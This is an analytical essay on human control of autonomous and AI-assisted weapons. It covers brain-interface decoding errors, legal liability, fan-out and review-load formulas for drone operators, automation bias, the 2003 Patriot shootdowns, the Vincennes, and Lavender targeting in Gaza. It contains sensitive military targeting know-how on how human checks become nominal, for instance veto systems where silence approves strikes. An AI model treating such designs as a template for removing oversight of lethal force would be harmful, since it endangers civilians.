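Approving or rejecting a target takes only one selection, so even a slow interface could keep up with a proposal every thirty seconds. Errors are a bigger problem than speed. Suppose the operator wants to reject 100 of the hour's 120 proposals and approve 20, and the decoder gets one answer in ten wrong. It would turn 10 rejections into approvals and 2 approvals into rejections. The drones would receive 28 approvals, and 10 of them, more than a third, would be for targets the operator had tried to reject.

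The system could ask for every approval twice. If the errors were independent, only about one rejection in a hundred would then be read as an approval, though the system would also block around four of the twenty intended strikes. But errors often share a cause, such as a loose electrode or a tired operator, so the second answer is likely to be wrong as well. A better safeguard is to show or signal the decoded command and give the operator time to cancel it by some other means, such as a button. If the operator has a button, though, it may make more sense to use it for the approval itself.

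A measurement in bits also does not reflect the harm an error could cause. The formula gives mistaking one empty truck for another the same weight as mistaking a truck for an ambulance. It also assumes that the operator meant to choose something. If the decoder checked for a command every three seconds, it would make 1,200 checks an hour, and false detections in 1 per cent of them would produce twelve commands that nobody had tried to give.

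### Whether a decoded signal is a decision

*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) compares two ways of firing a gun mounted on an uncrewed ground vehicle. With an active interface, the soldier looks through the vehicle's camera, identifies a target and deliberately imagines pressing a button. A reactive interface shows the soldier a stream of images for 200 to 500 milliseconds each, and fires when it detects the brain's response to a target, before the soldier is aware of having seen one.

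Koecke considers the active interface lawful because a soldier using it can hesitate and look around, as one with a remote control can. That seems right about the soldier's decision, but she largely assumes that the decoder reads the imagined button press correctly. A weapon that fired one in ten times when the soldier had decided not to shoot would have trouble passing any serious legal review.

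The reactive case is harder, and lawyers worried about it well before the technology existed. White (2008) notes in *Brave New World* that a war crimes prosecutor usually has to prove both a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. The brain can recognise and classify an object in about 200 milliseconds, before the person becomes conscious of it. Ambiguous objects take longer, and the difference between a fighter and a civilian is often ambiguous. White argues that if the weapon fires at first recognition, the pilot may have neither acted voluntarily nor intended to kill.

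White relies partly on experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked while watching a dot move round a clock face, and to report where the dot was when they first became aware of intending to move. Brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of their intention only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought people still had a brief chance to consciously veto the movement, which they would lose if an interface acted on the early brain activity.

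Both the science and its legal meaning are in dispute. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that Libet assumes people can't begin to consider a veto until they are conscious of what they might veto. Stephen Morse, a legal scholar, argues that "people commit crimes", not brains, and that courts will almost never have a recording of a defendant's brain at the moment of the crime. White replies that courts probably would have a recording if the weapon was brain-controlled, although the accused might invoke the right against self-incrimination and refuse to hand it over.

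The legal problem remains even if Libet was wrong about free will, because it arises whenever a weapon can fire before the soldier has had a chance to stop it. Whether a weapon can do this depends on its design.

Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, thinks White skipped the more basic question of whether the operator of such a weapon can apply the law at all. Proportionality requires someone to imagine the civilian harm an attack might cause and weigh it against a military advantage, although the two have no common unit. Noll argues that this takes conscious reasoning and language. A superior could review each target before the weapon fired, but the review would use up the time the interface was supposed to save.

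Koecke answers that soldiers in the heat of combat don't reason through targeting decisions in words either. She still reaches much the same conclusion as Noll, arguing that the soldier can neither predict nor veto the individual shot. In an example she takes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon and turns out to have shot a wolf that was after his goats. A soldier with a moment to think might work that out, but would probably take him for a gunman at first.

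Koecke argues that even if tests showed a soldier's instant reactions to be as good as the same soldier's considered judgements, this would not be enough, because attackers must take care throughout an operation and testing happens beforehand. She considers it nearly always feasible to let the soldier decide consciously, and sees no way for the instant reaction to do better. She also denies that speed justifies the risk, because a ban would slow both sides equally. This last argument is less convincing, since an army that cannot use its soldiers' reflexes might turn to a fully autonomous weapon instead of waiting for soldiers to think.

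The speed argument for brain-computer interfaces is weaker than it once was, because ordinary image-recognition software now labels a picture in a few hundredths of a second. White, Noll and Koecke all accept the premise that the brain recognises targets faster than a computer can. A brain may still handle an unusual scene better, but largely because it takes longer.

### Who answers for a decoding error

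Suppose the operator in the hypothetical case rejects a target, but the decoder registers approval and a drone kills a farmer. The operator did not intend the death and tried to prevent it. White reports that the ICRC, in advice on the mental element of war crimes, found that recklessness as well as intent can support criminal liability. An operator who knew that the decoder misread one answer in ten and kept using it might be reckless. The commander who issued the device, and who probably saw the test results, would have a weaker excuse.

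White therefore wants to widen command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. He would extend it to the people who approve such weapons and to those who design them, since they know most about the error rate. He thinks it is unfair to blame the operator merely for coming last in the chain.

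Noll calls this self-contradictory, because command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime or is about to, and White has just argued that the operator may not be capable of committing one. The objection holds against the doctrine as it stands, but it is weaker if the commander is charged for their own decision to connect a weapon to an interface with a known and unreasonable error rate. Some of White's wording suggests this kind of charge, though it is uncertain whether an international court would convict on that basis. *Neurotechnology & the law*, a feature for lawyers by Lloyd and Lambert, lists command responsibility and criminal liability among the difficult questions.

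Signals sent to the brain could make responsibility even harder to assign. Lubell and Al-Khateeb worry that soldiers who receive an AI system's findings directly in the brain may struggle to tell them from their own perceptions. These soldiers would formally be in the loop while doing little more than carrying out the software's choice. If commanders could monitor their soldiers' brain activity, they might have warning of a crime and so find it harder to claim they had no reason to suspect one.

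The signal can also come from more than one person. Noll describes a DARPA-supported study in which a computer combined the EEG responses of several people looking at images shown in rapid succession, and detected targets better than it could with one person's signals. If a weapon fired in response to the combined signals of five people, two of whom had not reacted to the target, it would be very hard to say which of them had decided to attack, but much easier to find out who had connected them to the weapon.

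## How many weapons one person can supervise

An operator with a faster interface still has the same amount of attention. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of platforms one operator can manage at an acceptable level of performance. They developed the idea for robots that need occasional help, such as search robots that get stuck, and it applies only imperfectly to drones that need an operator's permission to attack.

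### The fan-out formula

Suppose a drone can work unattended for some time before its performance drops too low, and the operator then needs some time to put it right. Researchers call these the neglect time (NT) and the interaction time (IT). Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up, which is IT/(NT + IT). If one robot takes up a fifth of the operator's time, the operator can manage five. Fan-out (FO) is therefore one divided by that share, which simplifies to

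FO = NT/IT + 1

If each drone works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise five drones, because the operator can help four others while the first works alone. This number is called the fan-out, calculated here as 120/30 + 1. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gives driving as an extreme case, since a driver can hardly neglect a car at all and so can't drive two at once.

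Five drones that need 30 seconds each would keep the operator busy for all 150 seconds of every cycle, and only if they never needed help at the same moment. In practice some will have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add a waiting time (WT):

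FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, this gives 120/50 + 1, or 3.4. The operator can now manage about three drones instead of five.

The new formula counts a drone's waiting time as operator working time. That is reasonable when the operator has failed to notice the drone, since nobody is using the time. It is more doubtful when the drone is waiting in a queue, because the operator is then working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

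### Where the formula fails

Both versions apply to identical drones that work independently, and to an operator who helps one at a time. They also use fixed average times, but these times depend on the number of drones. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and remembering takes longer when their situations are very different. Waiting time also grows with the number of drones. The 20 seconds in the example might be right for three drones and far too short for ten, so a planner can't measure the times with a few drones and then use the formula to justify giving one operator many.

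Neglect time is hard to measure too. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot could run before it got stuck or reached its goal, and found that this overestimated how long people left it alone. Users saw a dead end coming and stepped in early, or gave the robot short tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the usual model ignores false alarms, though a robot that calls for help without needing it still uses the operator's time.

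A high fan-out is not always an advantage. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person could manage more drones if they were slower, but the drones might get less done.

### Counting decisions instead of drones

Neglect time has a more basic limitation when applied to weapons. It ends when a drone stops doing its job well, but a drone that proposes a strike needs a person's decision even if it is doing its job perfectly.

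Suppose the twenty drones in the running example fly so reliably that each can work alone for an hour and then needs ten seconds of help. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 361. The drones would still propose 120 targets in that hour, and somebody would still have to look at them. The work this creates is better measured by the review load:

Review load = number of weapons × proposals per weapon per minute × minutes per review

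A load of 1.0 takes up all of one person's time. Each of the twenty drones makes a proposal every ten minutes, or 0.1 a minute. If a review takes one minute, the load is 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2.0, so the operator would need two hours to review one hour's proposals. The backlog would grow by one proposal a minute. If a drone spotted a truck half an hour into the mission, the operator would not start reviewing that proposal for another half an hour.

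Cutting each review to 20 seconds brings the load down to 0.67. Journalists reported that Israeli officers spent about that long on some targets in Gaza. An operator can recognise a truck in 20 seconds, but may not have time to check what is parked around it or whether people are walking towards it.

The other option is to keep the full minute and use fewer drones. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With a ceiling of 0.7, the operator can supervise 0.7/(0.1 × 1) = 7 drones.

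The ceiling has to be well below 1.0 partly because proposals do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and every review takes the same time t, then at any load L below 1.0 the average wait before a review begins is

Wait = t × L / [2 × (1 − L)]

| Drones | Time per review | Review load | Review work per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 minute | 2.0 | 120 minutes | Grows throughout the hour |
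| 20 | 20 seconds | 0.67 | 40 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 7 | 1 minute | 0.7 | 42 minutes | 70 seconds |
| 4 | 1 minute | 0.4 | 24 minutes | 20 seconds |

Even with seven drones, the average proposal is more than two minutes old by the time the operator decides. With nine, the load would rise to 0.9 and the average wait to four and a half minutes. A parked launcher may still be there, but the school bus from the earlier example could have arrived and stopped.

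Target proposals also arrive in bunches, which an average rate doesn't show. Drones that come across a convoy will propose many targets at once. If ten proposals arrive together and each takes a minute to review, the last one waits nine minutes, even if the rest of the hour is quiet.

The operator also has work beyond reviewing proposals. Suppose the operator approves one proposal in six and then watches each approved strike for a minute, ready to call it off. With seven drones, that adds seven minutes of work an hour and raises the load from 0.7 to about 0.82. To get back to 0.7, the operator would have to supervise six drones instead of seven.

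The number of drones is therefore a poor guide to whether one person can control their use of force. If four drones each propose a target every minute and each review takes one minute, the load is 4.0, twice that of the original twenty drones. Twenty drones that watch a road without proposing strikes create no review load.

### Experiments with simulated strikes

The experiments closest to this problem involve fairly small numbers of weapons. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that can change targets after launch, and Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, note that people have to monitor and control it in flight. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested how many such missiles one person could handle. In their simulation, 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected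 them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness got significantly worse. The study is also one of those behind the 70 per cent ceiling.

The task was mainly to match missiles to targets in time. Participants did decide to use force when they sent missiles to targets, but the results don't show how well they would have judged whether a target was lawful. The limit of somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles therefore applies to redirecting them, and there is little reason to expect the same limit for reviewing targets.

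In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people, most of them serving or trainee officers, supervised only four simulated drones but had more to do for each one. Their mission was to destroy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with thirteen. The researchers compared four versions of the software. The simplest listed the schedule as text, and another showed it as a timeline. A third also warned of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

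The biggest problem was that people did not notice when a drone needed attention. The resulting waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. They accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting to the fan-out formula for the busier sessions, their estimate of how many drones one person could manage fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the software.

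The version that gave advice was meant to reduce workload, but it did surprisingly badly. Its users spent their spare time trying to perfect the schedule, one suggestion at a time, and lost track of what the drones were doing. In the busier session they could not properly control even the four drones they had. Only three people used each version, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about this kind of advice.

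This experiment involved force more directly, since participants either armed and fired the weapons themselves or decided whether to veto the software. However, the mission plan had already assigned the targets, and the software could fire only if a drone was armed, at the right target and within the right period. Participants were supposed to judge whether firing was appropriate, but they didn't have to work out from a video whether the people beside a truck were soldiers.

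### Flights with fifty and a hundred

Trials with much larger groups have mostly tested other abilities. In 2015, the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 small aircraft together, which is good evidence that software can keep many aircraft in the air and apart from each other. The aircraft carried no weapons and the operator had no strikes to approve, so the flight didn't test how many targets a person can judge.

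DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested robot swarms in conditions closer to combat. Its teams sent mixed groups of ground robots and drones through mock towns at military training sites. At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two "swarm commanders", who took turns directing the robots through a virtual-reality headset. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* concludes that one person can.

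The team prepared a mission plan in advance. The commander started its phases and added group tasks, such as surveying a building, from a menu, but did not steer the robots. Software could choose which robots to send. In Oregon State University's podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these tasks to plays that a quarterback selects and adjusts.

Wearable sensors recorded signals such as heart rate and posture, and an algorithm used them to estimate workload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent were above the threshold for overload. At one estimate every five seconds, this comes to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Adams says the overload usually lasted three to five minutes at a time, for example when high winds caused trouble for the drones. Starting the prepared plan hardly changed the workload. According to ZME Science, the commanders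 tended to become overloaded when they had to create new tactics or reconsider who was doing what, and the number of robots mattered less.

Both commanders were on the core development team and regularly used the system for several hours a week, so new operators would probably find the job harder. The workload figures are also indirect. Adams and colleagues had trained the algorithm on a laboratory task in which people supervised a simulated aircraft, and they modeled the visual part of the workload instead of measuring it. That part would grow most if the commander had to examine targets.

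The OFFSET missions only simulated force. Printed square tags, similar to QR codes, stood for hostile fighters, civilians, explosives and other objects. A robot read a tag's number, looked up what it represented and could "neutralise" an enemy with a Bluetooth signal. The commander might decide to use force within the game by starting a phase of the mission meant to capture or disable an important target. But software can easily recognise a tag that represents a civilian, and the tags did not simulate a person picking up a rifle, surrendering or walking into the path of an attack. The trials tested whether a person could direct the search and respond to what it found, but left out most of what makes a target hard to judge.

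The single operator also had a lot of help, including people who changed the batteries and someone who walked through the launch area with a device that revived "neutralised" drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which split its work among five roles. Its swarm commander watched the mission but didn't give the robots orders. A separate operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the individual robots. Support staff can reduce an operator's load, but if several people share the target reviews, the team can no longer claim that one person controls the weapons.

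The number of machines one person can supervise seems to depend mostly on how many separate decisions they require, and a hundred robots can require fewer decisions than four. Cummings and Mitchell's participants struggled with four drones, whose separate schedules, routes and strikes they had to attend to. Adams's OFFSET commanders managed more than a hundred robots, and could give one order to many of them and leave the details to the robots. These commanders also had more training and newer software.

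### When the size of the group changes

During a real attack, the number of drones would change, because some would crash or hit their targets and others might arrive to replace them. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect the person supervising the drones.

In two studies, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. During each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to say which of four colours it was and rate the mental effort on a scale of one to seven. In one study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones per clip, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. In the other, 18 people saw between 8 and 24, and the number could change by up to 16.

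After a small reduction in group size, people tended to report at least as much effort as when the previous clip had shown a group of the same size, although several described the reduction as a relief. A small increase had the opposite effect, perhaps because viewers eased into the harder task. These effects were modest and disappeared when the size changed by eight or more. After changes that large, accuracy was worse if the group had grown and better if it had shrunk. An operator who has just lost two drones may therefore feel relieved but still find the work a little harder than expected for a group of that size. An operator who receives eight more at once is likely to miss things.

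Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots in small steps and using larger changes to clear the leftover strain. That could be sensible for surveillance, but the study involved no decisions about force, and a commander could hardly withdraw eight armed drones during an attack to rest the operator. The participants' only task was to watch. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems. They don't propose a maximum number of drones and consider a universal limit impractical because fan-out varies so much with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm.

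### Whether better autonomy solves the problem

Adams was not surprised that one person could supervise more than a hundred robots, because she had argued for years that people could manage larger groups if the robots could recover from problems on their own. In OFFSET, a drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly back without the commander's help. This kind of autonomy raises fan-out without weakening human control, because replacing a drone with a low battery requires no moral or legal judgement.

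The same argument can work for reviewing targets, but it depends on what the software takes over. Suppose the army wants to keep all twenty drones and reduce the review load from 2.0 to 0.67. It has at least three ways to do it:

- The operator spends 20 seconds on each proposal instead of a minute.
- Software discards 80 of the 120 proposals as unlikely to be valid targets, and the operator spends a minute on each of the other 40.
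- Software approves 80 proposals that it classes as obvious, and the operator spends a minute on each of the other 40.

All three produce the same load, so a workload sensor might not distinguish between them. But if software discards proposals, a person still approves every strike. The software's mistakes would let some real targets go, which could cost soldiers' lives, but would not in themselves cause a strike on the wrong people. If software approves proposals, the drones make up to 80 attacks that no person has reviewed, and the operator can supervise twenty drones comfortably because the software makes most of the decisions.

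Whether shorter reviews are acceptable depends on what the operator used to do in the 40 seconds that were cut. An operator might spend them finding the drone on the map, recalling the mission's limits and looking for a recent picture of the area. Software that puts all this on one screen would leave as much time for judgement as before. But if the operator had been using those seconds to look for civilians, the shorter review has removed part of the decision.

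Software can also choose what the operator looks at first. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a model on people's choices about which of a few robots to help, then used it to choose for them when there were too many robots to watch. In a study with twelve people, this helped with a simulated navigation task that involved no use of force. A similar method might put the most urgent target proposals first. That would support the operator if the remaining proposals stayed on hold until the operator reviewed them. But if they went ahead without review after a delay, the software's ranking would in effect decide which strikes a person got to judge.

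Veto systems are the easiest way to raise fan-out. An overloaded operator causes visible delays if a drone must have approval, but not if silence counts as approval, because the drone doesn't have to wait. Interaction time can then fall almost to zero, and the formula will give a huge fan-out even if the operator hasn't looked at a single target. In the running example, a one-minute review would take longer than the 30 seconds that Cummings and Mitchell allowed for a veto.

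Fan-out experiments would be more informative about weapons if they measured the quality of decisions as well as the operator's workload. Researchers could include some targets the operator should reject, such as a truck beside a crowded clinic, and record how many the operator fails to reject as the number of drones rises. In a veto system, they would have to count every such target the operator did not stop, including those the operator never saw.

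## Why a person's approval can fail as a check

Even if the operator with twenty drones has a full minute for every proposal, the review can be worthless. If the software is right about 108 of the hour's 120 proposals, an operator who approves everything will be right 90 per cent of the time, the same as the software alone. The operator helps only by catching some of the 12 mistakes without rejecting too many good targets. A high approval rate doesn't show whether this is happening, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking.

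### Six ways to approve without checking

An approval can add nothing for several reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The operator accepts a recommendation although the screen shows reasons to doubt it | The operator judges the same images better without the software's label |
| Loss of vigilance | After a long quiet spell, the operator stops looking closely | Mistakes rise with time on watch and fall after a break |
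| Too little time | The operator has to answer before finishing the check | The same operator catches more mistakes with longer to look |
| No independent information | Everything on the screen comes from the sensor or software that made the mistake | Extra time doesn't help, but a separate source does |
| No authority to refuse | The operator doubts the target but expects a superior to punish or overrule a refusal | Operators' private judgements differ from their recorded ones |
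| Loss of skill | The operator no longer knows what a wrong classification looks like | The operator does badly even with time and good evidence, and improves with practice |

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as favouring a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information". An operator who has seen nothing to contradict the software may be wrong to approve a target but isn't necessarily biased. The problems also make each other worse. For example, operators who rarely identify targets themselves lose practice, and may then rely on the software because they no longer trust their own judgment.

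### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist and traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, far above ordinary air traffic.

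During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence:

1. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad, because they covered many such missiles from around the world and not just the ones Iraq might have.
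2. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.
3. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The Tornado's equipment for answering had probably lost power without warning its crew. A simpler, unencrypted code was in use by all coalition aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it.
4. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

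The crew had little information that could have shown them they were wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The failed query must have looked like confirmation, but the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria, so the crew's check partly repeated the software's.

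The crew's training made matters worse because it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry considered them fully trained, but on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because even a very sceptical crew would have had one minute to decide and almost no independent evidence, although they could have held fire.

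After this, commanders tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

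A person gave the order that led to the launch, but apparently nobody had decided to attack. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight. He notes that a battery facing ballistic missiles often has too little time to wait for permission from another headquarters.

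Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that earlier tests had shown the Army problems with how Patriot classified what it tracked, but that operator training never included these findings. Crews drilled set routines instead of learning to question a classification. The Army general who asked for Hawley's study also worried about vigilance, and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

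Coalition flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. A system that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would still raise about four false alarms, so almost a third of its alarms would be about friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the system was right 99.99 per cent of the time would trust each alarm far too much.

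### The Vincennes in 1988

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had collected accurate data, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to, and they misidentified the airliner.

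The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal and matched it to the airliner. Cox (2018), in the US Navy history *The Fog of War*, thinks the signal most likely came from an F-14 fighter on the ground. The operator's equipment was still pointed at the airfield because its range setting didn't follow a moving target automatically. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it, partly because the flight was late and the schedule involved a change of time zone.

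The captain had less than five minutes to decide. In Cox's account, he asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had by then given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. The airliner was climbing, and the original investigators couldn't explain the false report. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, treats the change in track numbers as one possible cause. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude report alone had determined the captain's decision, since an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and not answering its warnings.

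Telling operators to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been poor advice aboard the Vincennes, where the radar's altitude data contradicted what the crew believed. The design of Aegis still contributed to the crew's mistake. Reusing a track number can cause confusion, and the crew had to work out from changing figures whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The chairman recommended looking at ways to show this on the main display.

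### Evidence beyond single accidents

People have long supervised automated weapons in air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems and examines prominent failures, including Flight 655. According to Bode's summary, it argues that decades of such automation have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in specific situations where people use force. If so, each new function may have looked like a modest aid to the operator, while all of them together left the operator little to decide.

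The catalogue is good evidence that the Patriot's problems are part of a wider pattern in how militaries design and use these systems. But a study of known failures can't show how often operators stop a bad engagement, because a prevented strike seldom leads to an inquiry.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested people's reliance on advice directly. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Each did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully obscured.

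Participants answered first. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who did well in practice also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. This fits the idea that people defer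 more when they lose skill.

Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, however, because someone who drops a wrong answer for correct advice has used the software well. Among participants who did poorly in practice, about half of the relevant switches made by those who knew least about AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent of those made by participants who knew most. When the adviser was extensively tested, participants also switched to follow the human analyst more often than the algorithm, so some of what looks like faith in machines may be deference to an expert.

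The participants were members of the public, not trained operators, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also gave their own answer before seeing any advice. A drone operator who receives a picture already labelled "military truck" never forms that first opinion, and might defer to the AI more than the participants did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who tends to rely on AI than about how often a soldier would approve a bad target.

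### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The shortest reported reviews come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, the software introduced earlier as a source of alleged targets. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

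The Israeli military denied the account, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful. Outsiders can't easily tell which version is right, since the officers are anonymous and the records are secret.

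If the officers' account is right, more time alone would not have made their approval an effective check. Nearly all the fighters were men, but so were many civilians, so confirming that someone was a man was little evidence that he was a fighter. The officers also said the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name. In practice they lacked independent information, even if they could have found it in a file.

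The reporting on Iran is less detailed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that American forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That pace, about one target every 86 seconds, doesn't prove that the reviews were short, because 42 people each working one eight-hour shift could have spent 20 minutes on each target. Judging the quality of the reviews would require knowing how many people checked the targets, what they looked at and how many they rejected. Enforcing any treaty rule that requires people to verify such targets would take the same information.

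Lavender and the chatbot only recommend targets, so they are not autonomous weapons. The people who order and carry out the attacks can still notice a mistake, though a pilot with a list of coordinates may not be able to check who is there. By contrast, a drone operator's approval can be the last human act before the strike.

The kind of judgement also differs, because the operator of the twenty drones can see whether a target is a truck, but nobody can see from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group. Drone operators do face the same pressure from a long queue and the same temptation to check whatever is quickest. The 20-second figure does not apply to drones as a general limit, because some targets take much longer to check than others.

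### What might make approval a better check

Kahn and colleagues studied air defence as well as accidents with Tesla cars and airliners, and recommend better training, design and procedures. The evidence for particular remedies comes mostly from accident inquiries and non-military research, so it is suggestive at best.

The case for showing the operator independent evidence on the screen is perhaps the strongest. The Tornado inquiry thought that a wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The evidence has to be independent of the data the software used, and the Vincennes case shows that it also has to be easy to notice. In the running example, the operator could see a wide view from a second drone, or could classify the image before the software's label appears. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered before seeing the advice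 and mostly kept their answers, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much the order matters.

A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado. A delay helps when new information is likely to arrive, as when an aircraft turns or a school bus comes into view, but it does little if the operator spends it looking at the same misleading picture. The standby order before the F/A-18's loss was meant to create a pause, but it failed because the person ending the pause didn't understand what would happen next. A crew facing a real anti-radiation missile also might not survive a long delay.

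Shorter watches should help operators stay alert during quiet missions. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. But shorter watches also mean more handovers, when the new operator knows least. Hawley complains that the Army moves Patriot crews out of hands-on roles before they become truly proficient, so an army might do best to shorten watches but keep operators in the same job for longer.

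Test cases with known answers can measure how well an operator catches bad targets. Airport X-ray systems already insert images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to see what they miss. A commander could do the same by mixing bad targets into the proposals an operator reviews, provided the drones couldn't strike them. If the operator rejected all 60 of 60 planted targets, the commander could be about 95 per cent confident that the operator wrongly approves fewer than one in twenty targets of that kind.

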